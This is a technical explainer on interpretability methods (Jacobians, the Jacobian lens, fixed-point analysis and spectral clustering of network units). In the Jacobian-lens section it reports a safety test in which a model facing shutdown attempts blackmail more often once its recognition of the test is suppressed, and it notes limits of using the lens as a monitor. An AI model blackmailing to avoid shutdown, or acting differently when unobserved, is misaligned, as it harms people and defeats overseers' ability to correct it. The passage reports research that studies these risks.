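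One 2025 study found that autoencoder features worked better than the original activations for classifying texts, but its baseline used only the activations at the last word or word fragment of each text. Another 2025 study also compared autoencoder features with a baseline that combined activations from the whole text, and the apparent advantage shrank. Other differences between the studies may have contributed, but a weak baseline can clearly make an autoencoder look better than it is.

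Some results are favourable. A 2026 system improved search across languages by using a sparse autoencoder to remove language-specific information from numerical summaries of texts, so that the search could match texts by meaning. Shi and colleagues also find that autoencoder features and similar ones are useful for detecting concepts and changing a network's behaviour in particular settings.

If a researcher knows what to look for and has labelled examples, a probe or a difference of averages is the natural first choice, and an autoencoder has to perform better to justify the extra work. The case for an autoencoder is stronger when nobody knows which properties to label. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable set of features can help with such exploration, even if it does worse on a predefined task. But each new feature then needs testing on examples that were not used to choose its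 label, including near misses, because autoencoders can get similar interpretability scores on trained and untrained networks.

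## Measuring how activations affect outputs with the Jacobian

The Jacobian from a hidden layer to the outputs measures how the outputs respond to small changes in that layer's activations. A probe finds a direction that carries a chosen property, and a sparse autoencoder finds directions that reconstruct the activations, but neither measures this response. Researchers use the Jacobian to explain how a memory lasts or fades in recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves. In language models, they have recently used it to find which words an activation makes the model more likely to write.

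### Computing the Jacobian and ranking directions

In training, backpropagation starts from the loss. To compute a Jacobian, a researcher instead runs it from each output in turn, and each backward pass gives one row of the matrix. The Jacobian of 10 outputs with respect to 500 hidden units therefore takes 10 passes.

A researcher can also build the table one column at a time by changing one activation slightly, running the network again and dividing the change in each output by the change in the activation. This is approximate and takes 500 extra runs in the same example, but it is a good check on the code. *JLence*, a personal project that reimplements a Jacobian method for small language models, reports that such a check agreed to within about 1 to 2 per cent.

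Suppose two hidden units feed two outputs, and the backward sweeps give these rows:

| | nudge h1 | nudge h2 |
|---|---|---|
| change in y1 | 3 | 0 |
| change in y2 | 4 | 5 |

A small nudge to h1 changes the outputs by (3, 4) times the nudge, and the length of (3, 4) is 5. A nudge to h2 changes them by (0, 5) times the nudge, which also has length 5. Tested one at a time, the two units seem equally influential. But nudging them together has a much larger effect than nudging them in opposite directions, and the singular value decomposition shows how much larger. It writes the Jacobian as a product of three matrices:

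J = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are the input directions, the columns of U are the paired output directions, and Σ contains the singular values, from largest to smallest. For the table above, they are:

| Input direction | Output direction | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | (1, 3)/√10 | 6.71 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | (3, −1)/√10 | 2.24 |

A nudge along the first direction changes the output three times as much as a nudge of equal length along the second. But if the activations hardly vary along the first direction on real inputs, that direction may account for little of what the network does, however large its singular value.

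When two singular values are equal, the directions that go with them are arbitrary. A 2×2 matrix that doubles every nudge has singular values 2 and 2, and any two perpendicular input directions can be used. When two singular values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can rotate their directions a lot. The matrix with rows (2.01, 0) and (0, 1.99) has input directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Changing each entry by 0.01 to get rows (2, 0.01) and (0.01, 2) keeps the singular values the same but rotates the input directions by 45°.

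Interpreting one such direction by itself is therefore risky, and comparing whole groups of directions is safer. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) compare groups of directions in Ouro, a language model that runs the same 48 layers four times. They found that the 32 strongest directions in different passes had overlap scores above 0.8, compared with 0.016 for random groups.

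### Fixed points and memory in recurrent networks

A recurrent network computes its next state from its current state h and any new input u:

h(t + 1) = F(h(t), u)

A fixed point is a state that the update rule F leaves unchanged as long as the input stays the same. If the network is slightly away from a fixed point, each step multiplies the displacement by approximately J, the Jacobian of F at the fixed point. If the displacement is along an eigenvector of J, each step multiplies it by approximately the corresponding eigenvalue λ.

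According to *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, a displacement along an eigenvector shrinks if the size of its eigenvalue λ is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and persists if it is very close to 1. If a network stores a value as a displacement with λ = 0.99, a fraction 0.99ⁿ of the value remains after n steps, and half of it is gone after ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 steps. The value halves in less than seven steps with λ = 0.9, and in about 693 with λ = 0.999. When λ is near 1, a small error in estimating it therefore greatly changes the estimate of how long the memory lasts.

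Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this idea into a procedure for trained networks. Their networks change continuously, so F(x) is the velocity of the network at state x, and it is zero at a fixed point. They define

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

which is zero at fixed points and small wherever the network barely moves. They take many starting states from the network's ordinary activity and adjust each one to make q as small as possible. Then they compute the Jacobian and its eigenvalues at each state they reach. In continuous time the dividing line is 0 instead of 1, so a displacement shrinks if the eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive. (Some eigenvalues are complex numbers. Their real part then decides between shrinking and growing, and their imaginary part gives the speed of rotation.)

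One of their examples has only two variables. The rate of change of x1 is (1 − x1²)·x2, and the rate of change of x2 is x1/2 − x2. Both rates are zero at (1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5) and (0, 0). At the first two points both eigenvalues are −1, so nearby states return to them. At (0, 0) the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so it is a saddle, which attracts states along one direction and repels them along another. Running the system forwards leads to the stable points, and running it backwards would lead to points that repel in every direction. Minimising q finds saddles, which neither of these methods does.

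Sussillo and Barak then trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. Each of its three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output has to hold the sign of that input's latest pulse and ignore the other inputs. From 600 starting states, the procedure found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The remaining 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and paths starting near them led to the stable points.

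To check whether the network used the saddles, the researchers raised the strength of one input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew stronger, the network's path passed closer to a saddle, until the network switched to the new memory. This result is more convincing than the map of fixed points alone because it comes from disturbing the full network. *Taming the chaos gently* later repeated the task with a 500-unit network and a different learning rule, and that network also learned to hold each state and switch between them.

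Linearisation can work further from a fixed point than the theory guarantees. Sussillo and Barak trained another network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies. For each frequency, they found a fixed point with two unstable directions in the middle of the network's circular path. The path stayed far from that point, but the imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalues closely matched the required frequency.

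Researchers still use the method. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* applies it to networks trained on many tasks, and *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends it by fitting curved surfaces that are tangent to the eigenvector directions at a fixed point. The equations for motion on these surfaces are nonlinear, so they can describe behaviour that a single Jacobian cannot.

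### The Jacobian lens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token's position it keeps a list of activations, called the residual stream, which every layer uses and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine which token it is likely to write next. In the middle layers, the list is not yet in a form that W_U can reliably convert into meaningful scores.

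Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to bridge this gap. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they published the method in July 2026. They start with a layer ℓ and a position t in a prompt. A small change to the activations there affects the final layer's activations at the same position and at later positions t′, and a Jacobian describes each of these effects. They average the Jacobians over positions and over one thousand prompts, which resemble the text used in a model's initial training:

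J(ℓ) = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

This gives one square matrix per layer, which they compute once and reuse. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J(ℓ) and treat the result as if it came from the final layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ)·h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before unembedding, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the readout.

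Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many prompts to isolate an activation's general tendency to make the model output a word. A Jacobian from one prompt also reflects how the model uses that activation in that prompt. The averaged matrix J(ℓ) also gives each token a direction in the hidden layer, its lens vector, which is the token's row in W_U·J(ℓ). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, once the linear parts of the final rescaling are folded into W_U, this is the direction in which a small nudge raises the token's score fastest on average.

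An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix directly to activations in the middle layers, which is equivalent to setting J(ℓ) to the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues report that it agrees closely with their lens in the last few layers and captures much of the same structure, but is less reliable in earlier layers. Another method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's final output. They found that the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate steps of a calculation and show the answer.

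The Jacobian lens is interesting because it can show the intermediate steps of a calculation. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top readout from Claude Opus 4.5 was first 21, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers.

### Changing the words in the readout

A readout could be accurate and still have no role in producing the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed activations along the lens vectors. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the readout, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They swapped the activation's coordinates along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tested 50 questions of this type, each time using a randomly chosen replacement from the same category.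 The answer changed as predicted in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and with Opus 4.5.

The model appears to use the animal to work out the number. In successful trials with Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the numbers. If the lens vector for "ant" produced the new answer only because it already contained a little of "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

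They also represented the intermediate concepts without the lens. For each concept, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the resulting direction into a part built from at most 25 lens vectors and a remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
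|---|---|
| The two lens vectors | 60% |
| The part built from lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their normal values | 6% |

The part of the direction built from lens vectors typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of its variance but produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back along the lens vectors.

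Some tasks do not depend on these vectors. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and swapped the lens vector for that language with the vector for another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was in the readout in both cases, so the readout alone doesn't show which tasks use the information.

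In a broader lesion test, they removed the ten most active lens directions at every position in a range of layers. They spared directions for tokens the model was already likely to write next, so that the lesion would not simply block the answer. When they lesioned the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly.

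A smaller lesion affected a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the executive plans to shut it down. The researchers removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model then said the situation was a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. It still declined to blackmail in most of the altered runs, so recognising the test was only one reason it behaved well.

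### Limits of the readout

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads) appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to notice that they belong together. Some concepts may have no suitable token. The readout is also an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without any sign of how the model relates them.

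In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are noisy and mostly meaningless. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. They also cannot make sense of some readouts from later layers.

An activation can be broken down into lens vectors in more than one way, because there are more tokens in the vocabulary than activations in the list. The three colour directions in the superposition example had the same problem. They add up to zero, so adding an equal amount of all three changes the description but not the activations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore look for a combination of a few vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative amounts. The points that such combinations can reach form what they call the J-space, which accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in any layer.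 Practised behaviour may bypass the J-space altogether, so they do not claim that monitoring it would catch every harmful plan.

### The comparison with conscious access

Gurnee and colleagues named their paper after global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in people when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They use "conscious" only in this functional sense and take no position on whether language models have experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses from experts the company invited, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory.

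Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark. They accept several parallels with a global workspace: the model can report the contents of the J-space, use the same content for many tasks and do routine work without it. The ability to report is partly built into the method, since the lens picks out activations that make the model say particular words. The same directions also affect unspoken steps of reasoning, which is more informative because the lens's definition doesn't guarantee it.

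Dehaene and Naccache's main reservation is about ignition, the sudden, self-amplifying burst of brain activity that occurs when a stimulus reaches awareness. The activity from a slightly weaker stimulus fades away. Gurnee and colleagues later added a test in which they blended the inputs for two country names in different proportions. In early layers the activations followed the proportions smoothly, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the model they switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and Naccache say the added results point to a system with limited capacity, but they still list full ignition as something to demonstrate.

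They also point out that the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, whereas a language model passes each token through its layers once. They acknowledge that successive layers may partly serve as a loop, as may the model's rereading of its own output. Their theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons, but the J-space has no dedicated units. The J-space first seemed to have a higher capacity than human working memory, with about 25 active vectors compared with three or four items. But many of those vectors describe the same idea, and later analyses found only one or two coherent ideas per layer. The evidence therefore supports a similarity in function, but the two systems produce it in clearly different ways.

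### Tests by other researchers

In the most complete independent test so far, Wang and Reid ran the experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 64 layers. They fitted the lens on 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

| Experiment | Claude models | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the item the model is about to name (new item among the five likeliest tokens) | 59–88% | 69% |
| Swap an unspoken intermediate concept | 54–70% | 52% |
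| Swap one concept across 16 kinds of question | 40% | 42% |
| Add a concept and ask the model to report it | reported in most trials | not reported |

The swaps also worked well in Qwen, a different company's model. Qwen did not reliably report an added concept, however, as no added concept ranked higher than 173rd among its possible next tokens. In Wang and Reid's own lesion test, removing the lens direction for a concept in the question left 72 per cent of Qwen's correct answers intact, compared with all of them when the direction removed was for an unrelated word. The effect is therefore specific to the concept, but most of the answers do not depend on that one direction.

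Wang and Reid also found that Qwen could hold less than one word of a list in a form the lens could read, and they compare this with 25 for Claude. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 25 counts active lens vectors, many of them for words the model has never read. When Gurnee and colleagues tested lists of unrelated words, about six of the words were present at once. Qwen's result is still low, but the gap is much smaller than the comparison suggests.

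*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the lens on Minerva-7B by looking for answers that the model represents but does not give. In the middle-to-late layers, the Jacobian lens found 25 such cases and the logit lens found 21, a modest gain for the extra calculation. Intervening on the target token's direction corrected 11 answers, while intervening on a random direction or an unrelated token's direction corrected none. Smaller reproductions include JLence, which covers Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which works through an example on an open model.

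The lens did less well as a detector in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The researchers used it at the start of a model's reply to predict whether the model would produce a particular marker. Anthropic's version of the readout had a median AUC of 0.531 over four benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. A longer list of relevant words raised the median to 0.717, though one benchmark stayed near chance. Anyone using the lens as a monitor therefore has to choose the words carefully and test them on the model in question.

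### Single-prompt Jacobians and steering

Averaging Jacobians loses accuracy on individual prompts. Golden (2025) instead uses equivalent linear mappings, which reproduce a language model's output on a single prompt. Many operations in these models multiply a signal by a factor that depends on the signal. Golden holds these factors fixed at their current values before backpropagation and calls the resulting matrix of derivatives a detached Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues note that this matrix reconstructs the output exactly, unlike their own average.

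For example, take a single unit that computes f(x) = x·s(x), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). At x = 2, s is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. If we freeze s at 0.881, the derivative is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the output exactly. The ordinary derivative is 1.091 because it also includes the change in s, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which doesn't match the output.

But the ordinary derivative predicts changes better. If x rises from 2 to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the ordinary derivative predicts, while the frozen one predicts 0.088. The frozen version is also exact only at the input where we froze it. At x = −2, it would give −1.762, but the true output is −0.238. So a matrix that reconstructs the output exactly at one input may not describe what would happen if the input were different.

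Jacobians can also suggest steering directions, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One candidate is the top input singular vector. Researchers can find it without choosing a target word, so it can reveal effects that nobody thought to look for, but the resulting change may have no useful meaning. Another candidate is a lens vector, which is computed for a chosen word.

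Even a lens vector can have side effects. In the table at the start of this section, suppose y1 and y2 are the scores of two words. Nudging h1 alone raises y1 fastest, by 3 times the nudge, but it also raises y2 by 4 times the nudge. A nudge of the same length along (5, −4) raises y1 by only 2.34 times the nudge but leaves y2 unchanged, so it is much better for making the first word more likely than the second.

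Directions chosen by their effects can also be more useful than directions chosen by how much the activations vary. *JLD* (2026) compares the two in an image network, using them to measure how different two pictures look. The measure's average score on four datasets was 0.905 with 64 directions from a Jacobian lens, 0.851 with 64 from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and 0.772 with 64 random directions.

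### Where linear analysis fails

A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but swaps and lesions are often large. Researchers can test how far the linear prediction holds by making the same change at several sizes and comparing the predicted and actual effects. In the tanh example from the first section, the prediction failed because the curve was nearly flat at the chosen input, and the same thing happens when a model is very confident.

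Suppose two parts of a network each add 10 to the score for "yes", and the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−score). At a score of 20, the derivative of the probability with respect to either part's contribution is about two billionths. Removing one part leaves the probability at 0.99995, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. The derivative and the single lesion therefore both miss how much the probability depends on the two parts together. The derivative of the score avoids this problem because it is 1 for each part. The Jacobian lens also stops before the softmax, but functions in the layers it differentiates through can still hide an effect where they are flat.

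Averaging the Jacobian over prompts can hide effects that are strong on every prompt. Let an output be y = a·b, where b is 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. The derivative with respect to a is b, so a has a strong effect on every prompt, but the average derivative is zero. A word such as "not" could reverse an effect in this way. Averaging the squares of the derivatives gives 1, which shows that y depends on a but not the sign of the effect.

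Wang and Reid observed this kind of cancellation. In Ouro, Jacobians for single prompts had a typical size of 1.3 to 1.5 near the layer they were predicting. The averaged Jacobian had a size of 1.24 one layer from its target, and between 0.13 and 0.3 at distances of more than 48 layers. In Qwen, the averaged Jacobian predicted the model's top token only 2 per cent of the time at a distance of 39 layers. But for a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", it recovered "Italy", which was not in the prompt. A few directions had a consistent effect across prompts, while most of the others cancelled out.

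An empty readout can therefore be misleading. When Wang and Reid fitted Ouro's lens to the final output, it showed only punctuation during the first three passes through the layers. With a separate lens fitted to the end of each pass, they could read "Italy" from the second pass onwards.

They suggest that the lens also cannot detect information the model holds but is not currently using. This seems too strong as a general rule. The averaged matrix is the same for every prompt and includes effects on later tokens, so unused information should still show up if it lies along a direction that usually affects the output. For example, Claude's readouts contained "orange" when the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens could still miss information stored in another form, so a researcher who sees nothing in the readout would need a probe or a lesion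 to check whether the information is there.

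## Grouping units into modules by spectral clustering

Neural networks may contain modules, which are groups of units that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest. If so, researchers could study each module separately and then combine the results. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) suggests that we can understand a network as a computer program with several steps only if it has some modularity of this kind. Researchers can use the Jacobian lens to read one activation, or a lesion to test units they have already chosen, but neither method divides a whole network into parts.

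Spectral clustering groups units into candidate modules using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from their similarities. It produces groups from any network, even a random one, so interpreting the groups requires a control.

### The algorithm

The researcher first turns the network into a graph, with a point for each unit and a weighted link between each pair of units that are connected or similar. The link weights go into a table A, with a row and a column for each unit. A unit's degree is the total weight of its links. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

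1. Compute the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹A, where I is the identity matrix and D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of clusters wanted.
3. Write these eigenvectors side by side as columns, so that each unit has a row of k numbers.
4. Group the rows with k-means. This method assigns each row to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

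Take four units in a ring. The links 1–2 and 3–4 have weight 1, and the links 2–3 and 4–1 have weight 0.1. Every unit has degree 1.1, so the normalised Laplacian is

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −0.91 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Unit 2 | −0.91 | 1 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | −0.09 | 1 | −0.91 |
| Unit 4 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.91 | 1 |

If we give each unit a number, this matrix replaces each number with the difference between it and the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers. A small eigenvalue therefore belongs to a list in which strongly linked units have nearly equal numbers. In the list (1, 1, 1, 1), all the numbers are equal, so its eigenvalue is 0. For (1, 1, −1, −1), the first row gives 1 − 0.91 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the other rows also give 0.18 times the original number, so the second eigenvalue is 0.18.

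With k = 2, units 1 and 2 both have the row (1, 1), and units 3 and 4 both have (1, −1), so k-means puts units 1 and 2 in one cluster and units 3 and 4 in the other.

To measure how good a division is, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, use the normalised cut:

normalised cut = sum over clusters of (weight of links leaving the cluster / total degree of its units)

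In the ring, links with a total weight of 0.2 leave each pair, and each pair has a total degree of 2.2. The normalised cut is 0.2/2.2 + 0.2/2.2 = 0.18. The table compares this division with two others.

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Division by sign | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | none | – |
| 0.18 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1, 2 and 3, 4 | 0.18 |
| 1.82 | (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1, 4 and 2, 3 | 1.82 |
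| 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1, 3 and 2, 4 | 2 |

The eigenvalues match the normalised cuts exactly because the ring is regular. In most graphs, the second eigenvalue is only a lower limit on the normalised cut of any division in two. Searching for the best division would be far too slow for a large network, since even 100 units can form two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. Spectral clustering avoids this search by letting each unit take any number instead of a group label, and k-means then turns the numbers into labels.

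Dividing by the total degree stops the method from splitting off a single weakly linked unit. Suppose a fifth unit is attached to unit 1 by a link of weight 0.05. Splitting it off cuts a link weight of 0.05, while separating the pairs cuts 0.2. But the 0.05 link is all of the fifth unit's link weight, so the normalised cut for splitting it off is 1.01, while the normalised cut for separating the pairs is still 0.18.

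### Choosing the number of clusters

A graph made of k separate pieces has exactly k eigenvalues of zero, and weak links between the pieces raise all but one of them slightly. A researcher can therefore estimate the number of clusters by finding the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. In the ring, this gap lies between 0.18 and 1.82, which suggests two clusters.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) used this gap on a task with a known structure. Each of four outputs was a nonlinear function of a different input, so a network could do the task with four separate modules. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 units, and Qian et al. treated two units as similar if their incoming weights had similar sizes.

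The gap after the fourth eigenvalue appeared only when the researchers added noise that grew with a unit's activity, as it does in living neurons. Four eigenvalues were then near 0 and the rest near 1. With noise of constant size, there was no clear division into four. Noise that grows with activity adds a penalty that depends on both a unit's activity and its outgoing weights. Constant noise acts like an ordinary penalty on large weights, which is the same whether or not the network mixes its inputs.

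So a network can learn a task with four independent parts without having four modules in its weights. Its early layers can mix the inputs and its later layers separate them again, as the two-unit network in the first section did.

### Three measures of similarity

The clusters also depend on what the links measure. One option, used by Filan and colleagues, is to link units in neighbouring layers by the absolute value of the weight between them, which requires no data. However, two networks that behave identically can have different weight graphs. If we double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the links change but the network still computes the same function.

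Another option is to link units whose activations rise and fall together. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) uses the squared correlation between the ranks of two units' activations over many inputs. This measure takes account of how the network is used, but two units can be correlated just because the features they respond to often occur together in the data.

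The remaining option is to use derivatives. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, define two measures of this kind for hidden units i and j:

output similarity = |average over inputs of Σ (∂y/∂hᵢ)(∂y/∂hⱼ)|, with the sum taken over the outputs y

loss similarity = |average over inputs of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ|

Two units have high output similarity if nudging each one changes the outputs in the same way or in exactly opposite ways. Loss similarity comes from the Hessian of the loss L with respect to activations instead of weights. It is high if nudging one unit changes how strongly the loss depends on the other. Both formulas take the absolute value after averaging, so effects with opposite signs on different inputs can cancel, as they can in the Jacobian lens.

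The three options can disagree even in a tiny network. Let two independent inputs feed four hidden units, which feed two outputs:

h1 = x1, h2 = x1, h3 = x2, h4 = x2  
y1 = h1 + h3, y2 = h2 + h4

| Links based on | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Correlated activations | h1, h2 and h3, h4 |
| Derivatives of the outputs | h1, h3 and h2, h4 |
| Weights | a tie |

Units h1 and h2 have identical activations because they copy the same input, while h1 and h3 have identical effects because they feed the same output. With a squared-error loss, the Hessian gives the same clusters as the output derivatives. In the weight graph, the inputs, hidden units and outputs form a single ring of eight points with equal links. Four ways of cutting this ring in half tie for the best score, two putting h1 with h2 and two putting h1 with h3. All of these groupings describe the network correctly.

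### Weight graphs and shuffled controls

Some networks have a low normalised cut just because they have a few large weights and many small ones. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered the shuffled networks. If the trained network has a lower normalised cut than the shuffled networks, the difference must come from how the weights are arranged.

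They trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to recognise handwritten digits, then continued training while pruning 90 per cent of the weights. Some networks used dropout, which switches off random units during training, and others used an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss. All the results below are for 12 clusters. Dividing the normalised cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's link weight that connects it to other clusters.

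| Network | Normalised cut | Average for shuffles | Share leaving the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% |
| After pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% |
| After pruning, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% |
| After pruning, with an L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 84% |

In each of the first three conditions, all five networks had a lower normalised cut than every one of their 50 shuffles, so the arrangement of the weights is not random. But the clusters are far from separate modules, since at least 70 per cent of their link weight connects to units outside them. With the L1 penalty, the shuffles were far easier to divide than the networks themselves.

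The result also depends on the number of clusters and the type of network. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, nearly all the pruned networks trained without a weight penalty beat their shuffles, but with two clusters none of the 40 tested did. Small convolutional networks trained on the same digits did not beat their shuffles after pruning. Six large ImageNet networks each beat at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, but often by very little. Inception-V3 had the lowest normalised cut of the six, at 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94, so almost all of its modularity comes from its architecture rather than from what it learned.

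Filan and colleagues then looked for the cause of the clusters by training networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and after pruning, their normalised cut matched that of their shuffles. With 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and their normalised cut fell to 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffles.

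This is about as much clustering as in the networks that learned to read digits, even though random images with random labels contain no meaningful sub-tasks. A cluster in the weights therefore suggests that the network has learned something, but doesn't show that it has divided a problem into sensible parts.

Tasks with separate parts can still strengthen the clusters. In one experiment, each picture showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. After pruning, these networks had a normalised cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles. When both digits were the same and the network only had to name the digit, the values were 8.92 and 9.04. Mixing pictures of digits with pictures of lines did not strengthen the clusters beyond what both datasets produced alone, as the normalised cut fell between their separate values.

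### Lesions and visualisations of clusters

Hod and colleagues tested whether clusters matter to a network's function by comparing each cluster with 19 random groups of units of the same size from the same layer. They split clusters that covered several layers into one group per layer. They then switched off each group and measured the overall loss of accuracy and how unevenly that loss was spread over the classes.

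The table shows results for clusters based on weights across the whole network. The two "unusual groups" columns show whether more groups than expected stood out from the random ones. The value expected by chance is 0.98. Average damage ranges from 0 to 2, where 1 means the same damage as random groups.

| Network | Unusual groups: total damage | Average damage | Unusual groups: uneven damage |
|---|---|---|---|
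| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 |

All four networks had more clusters that did heavy damage than chance would produce. But in two of them the average cluster did less damage than random groups, so a few important clusters must account for the result. The damage was rarely specific to one class, such as dogs or ships, though VGG on CIFAR-10 is the main exception.

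Hod and colleagues also generated an image to excite each group as strongly as possible. A single image could usually excite a cluster more than a random group, which suggests that the cluster's units respond to related features. This test is partly circular for clusters based on correlated activations, because the method already groups units that tend to be active together. The result is more informative for clusters based on weights. In ImageNet VGG-16, these clusters had a small but consistent advantage, scoring between 1.04 and 1.08 on the same scale from 0 to 2.

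The clusters' functions were clearest in networks trained to add two digits shown side by side. Nearly all the clusters in the first hidden layer responded mainly to one half of the picture, and random groups of units were much less one-sided. But the researchers had designed this task to have two halves, so they already knew what to look for. A cluster can pass both of their tests without anyone knowing which sub-task it performs, so the tests are mainly useful for choosing clusters to study further.

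### What drives a unit and what it affects

The units in the four-unit example grouped one way by inputs and another way by outputs. Lange and colleagues tested whether real networks show the same difference. They trained 270 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, on handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 per cent accuracy.

They compared what drives each pair of units by the covariance of their activations and by how similarly the units respond to small changes in the input. They compared what the units affect by output similarity and loss similarity. Each of the four measures also had a version that adjusted for differences in scale, making eight in total.

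The method finds clusters by maximising a score called Q, rather than by using the normalised cut. Q is the share of similarity inside clusters minus the share expected by chance. In the four-unit ring, dividing the units into the two strong pairs puts 4/4.4 = 0.91 of the link weight inside clusters. The share expected by chance is 0.5, so Q is 0.41. The method starts with eigenvectors, then reassigns units one at a time to improve the score. It also determines the number of clusters, which was rarely more than six.

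The measures of what drives units mostly agreed with one another, as did the measures of what units affect, but the two sets agreed little with each other. The researchers had expected all eight measures to give broadly the same clusters. Untrained networks showed the same disagreement between the two sets, and training reduced it only slightly.

The output-based measures probably agree in part because, in a ReLU network, the Hessian with respect to activations is built from the same Jacobian that defines output similarity. This would also explain why much of the agreement existed before training.

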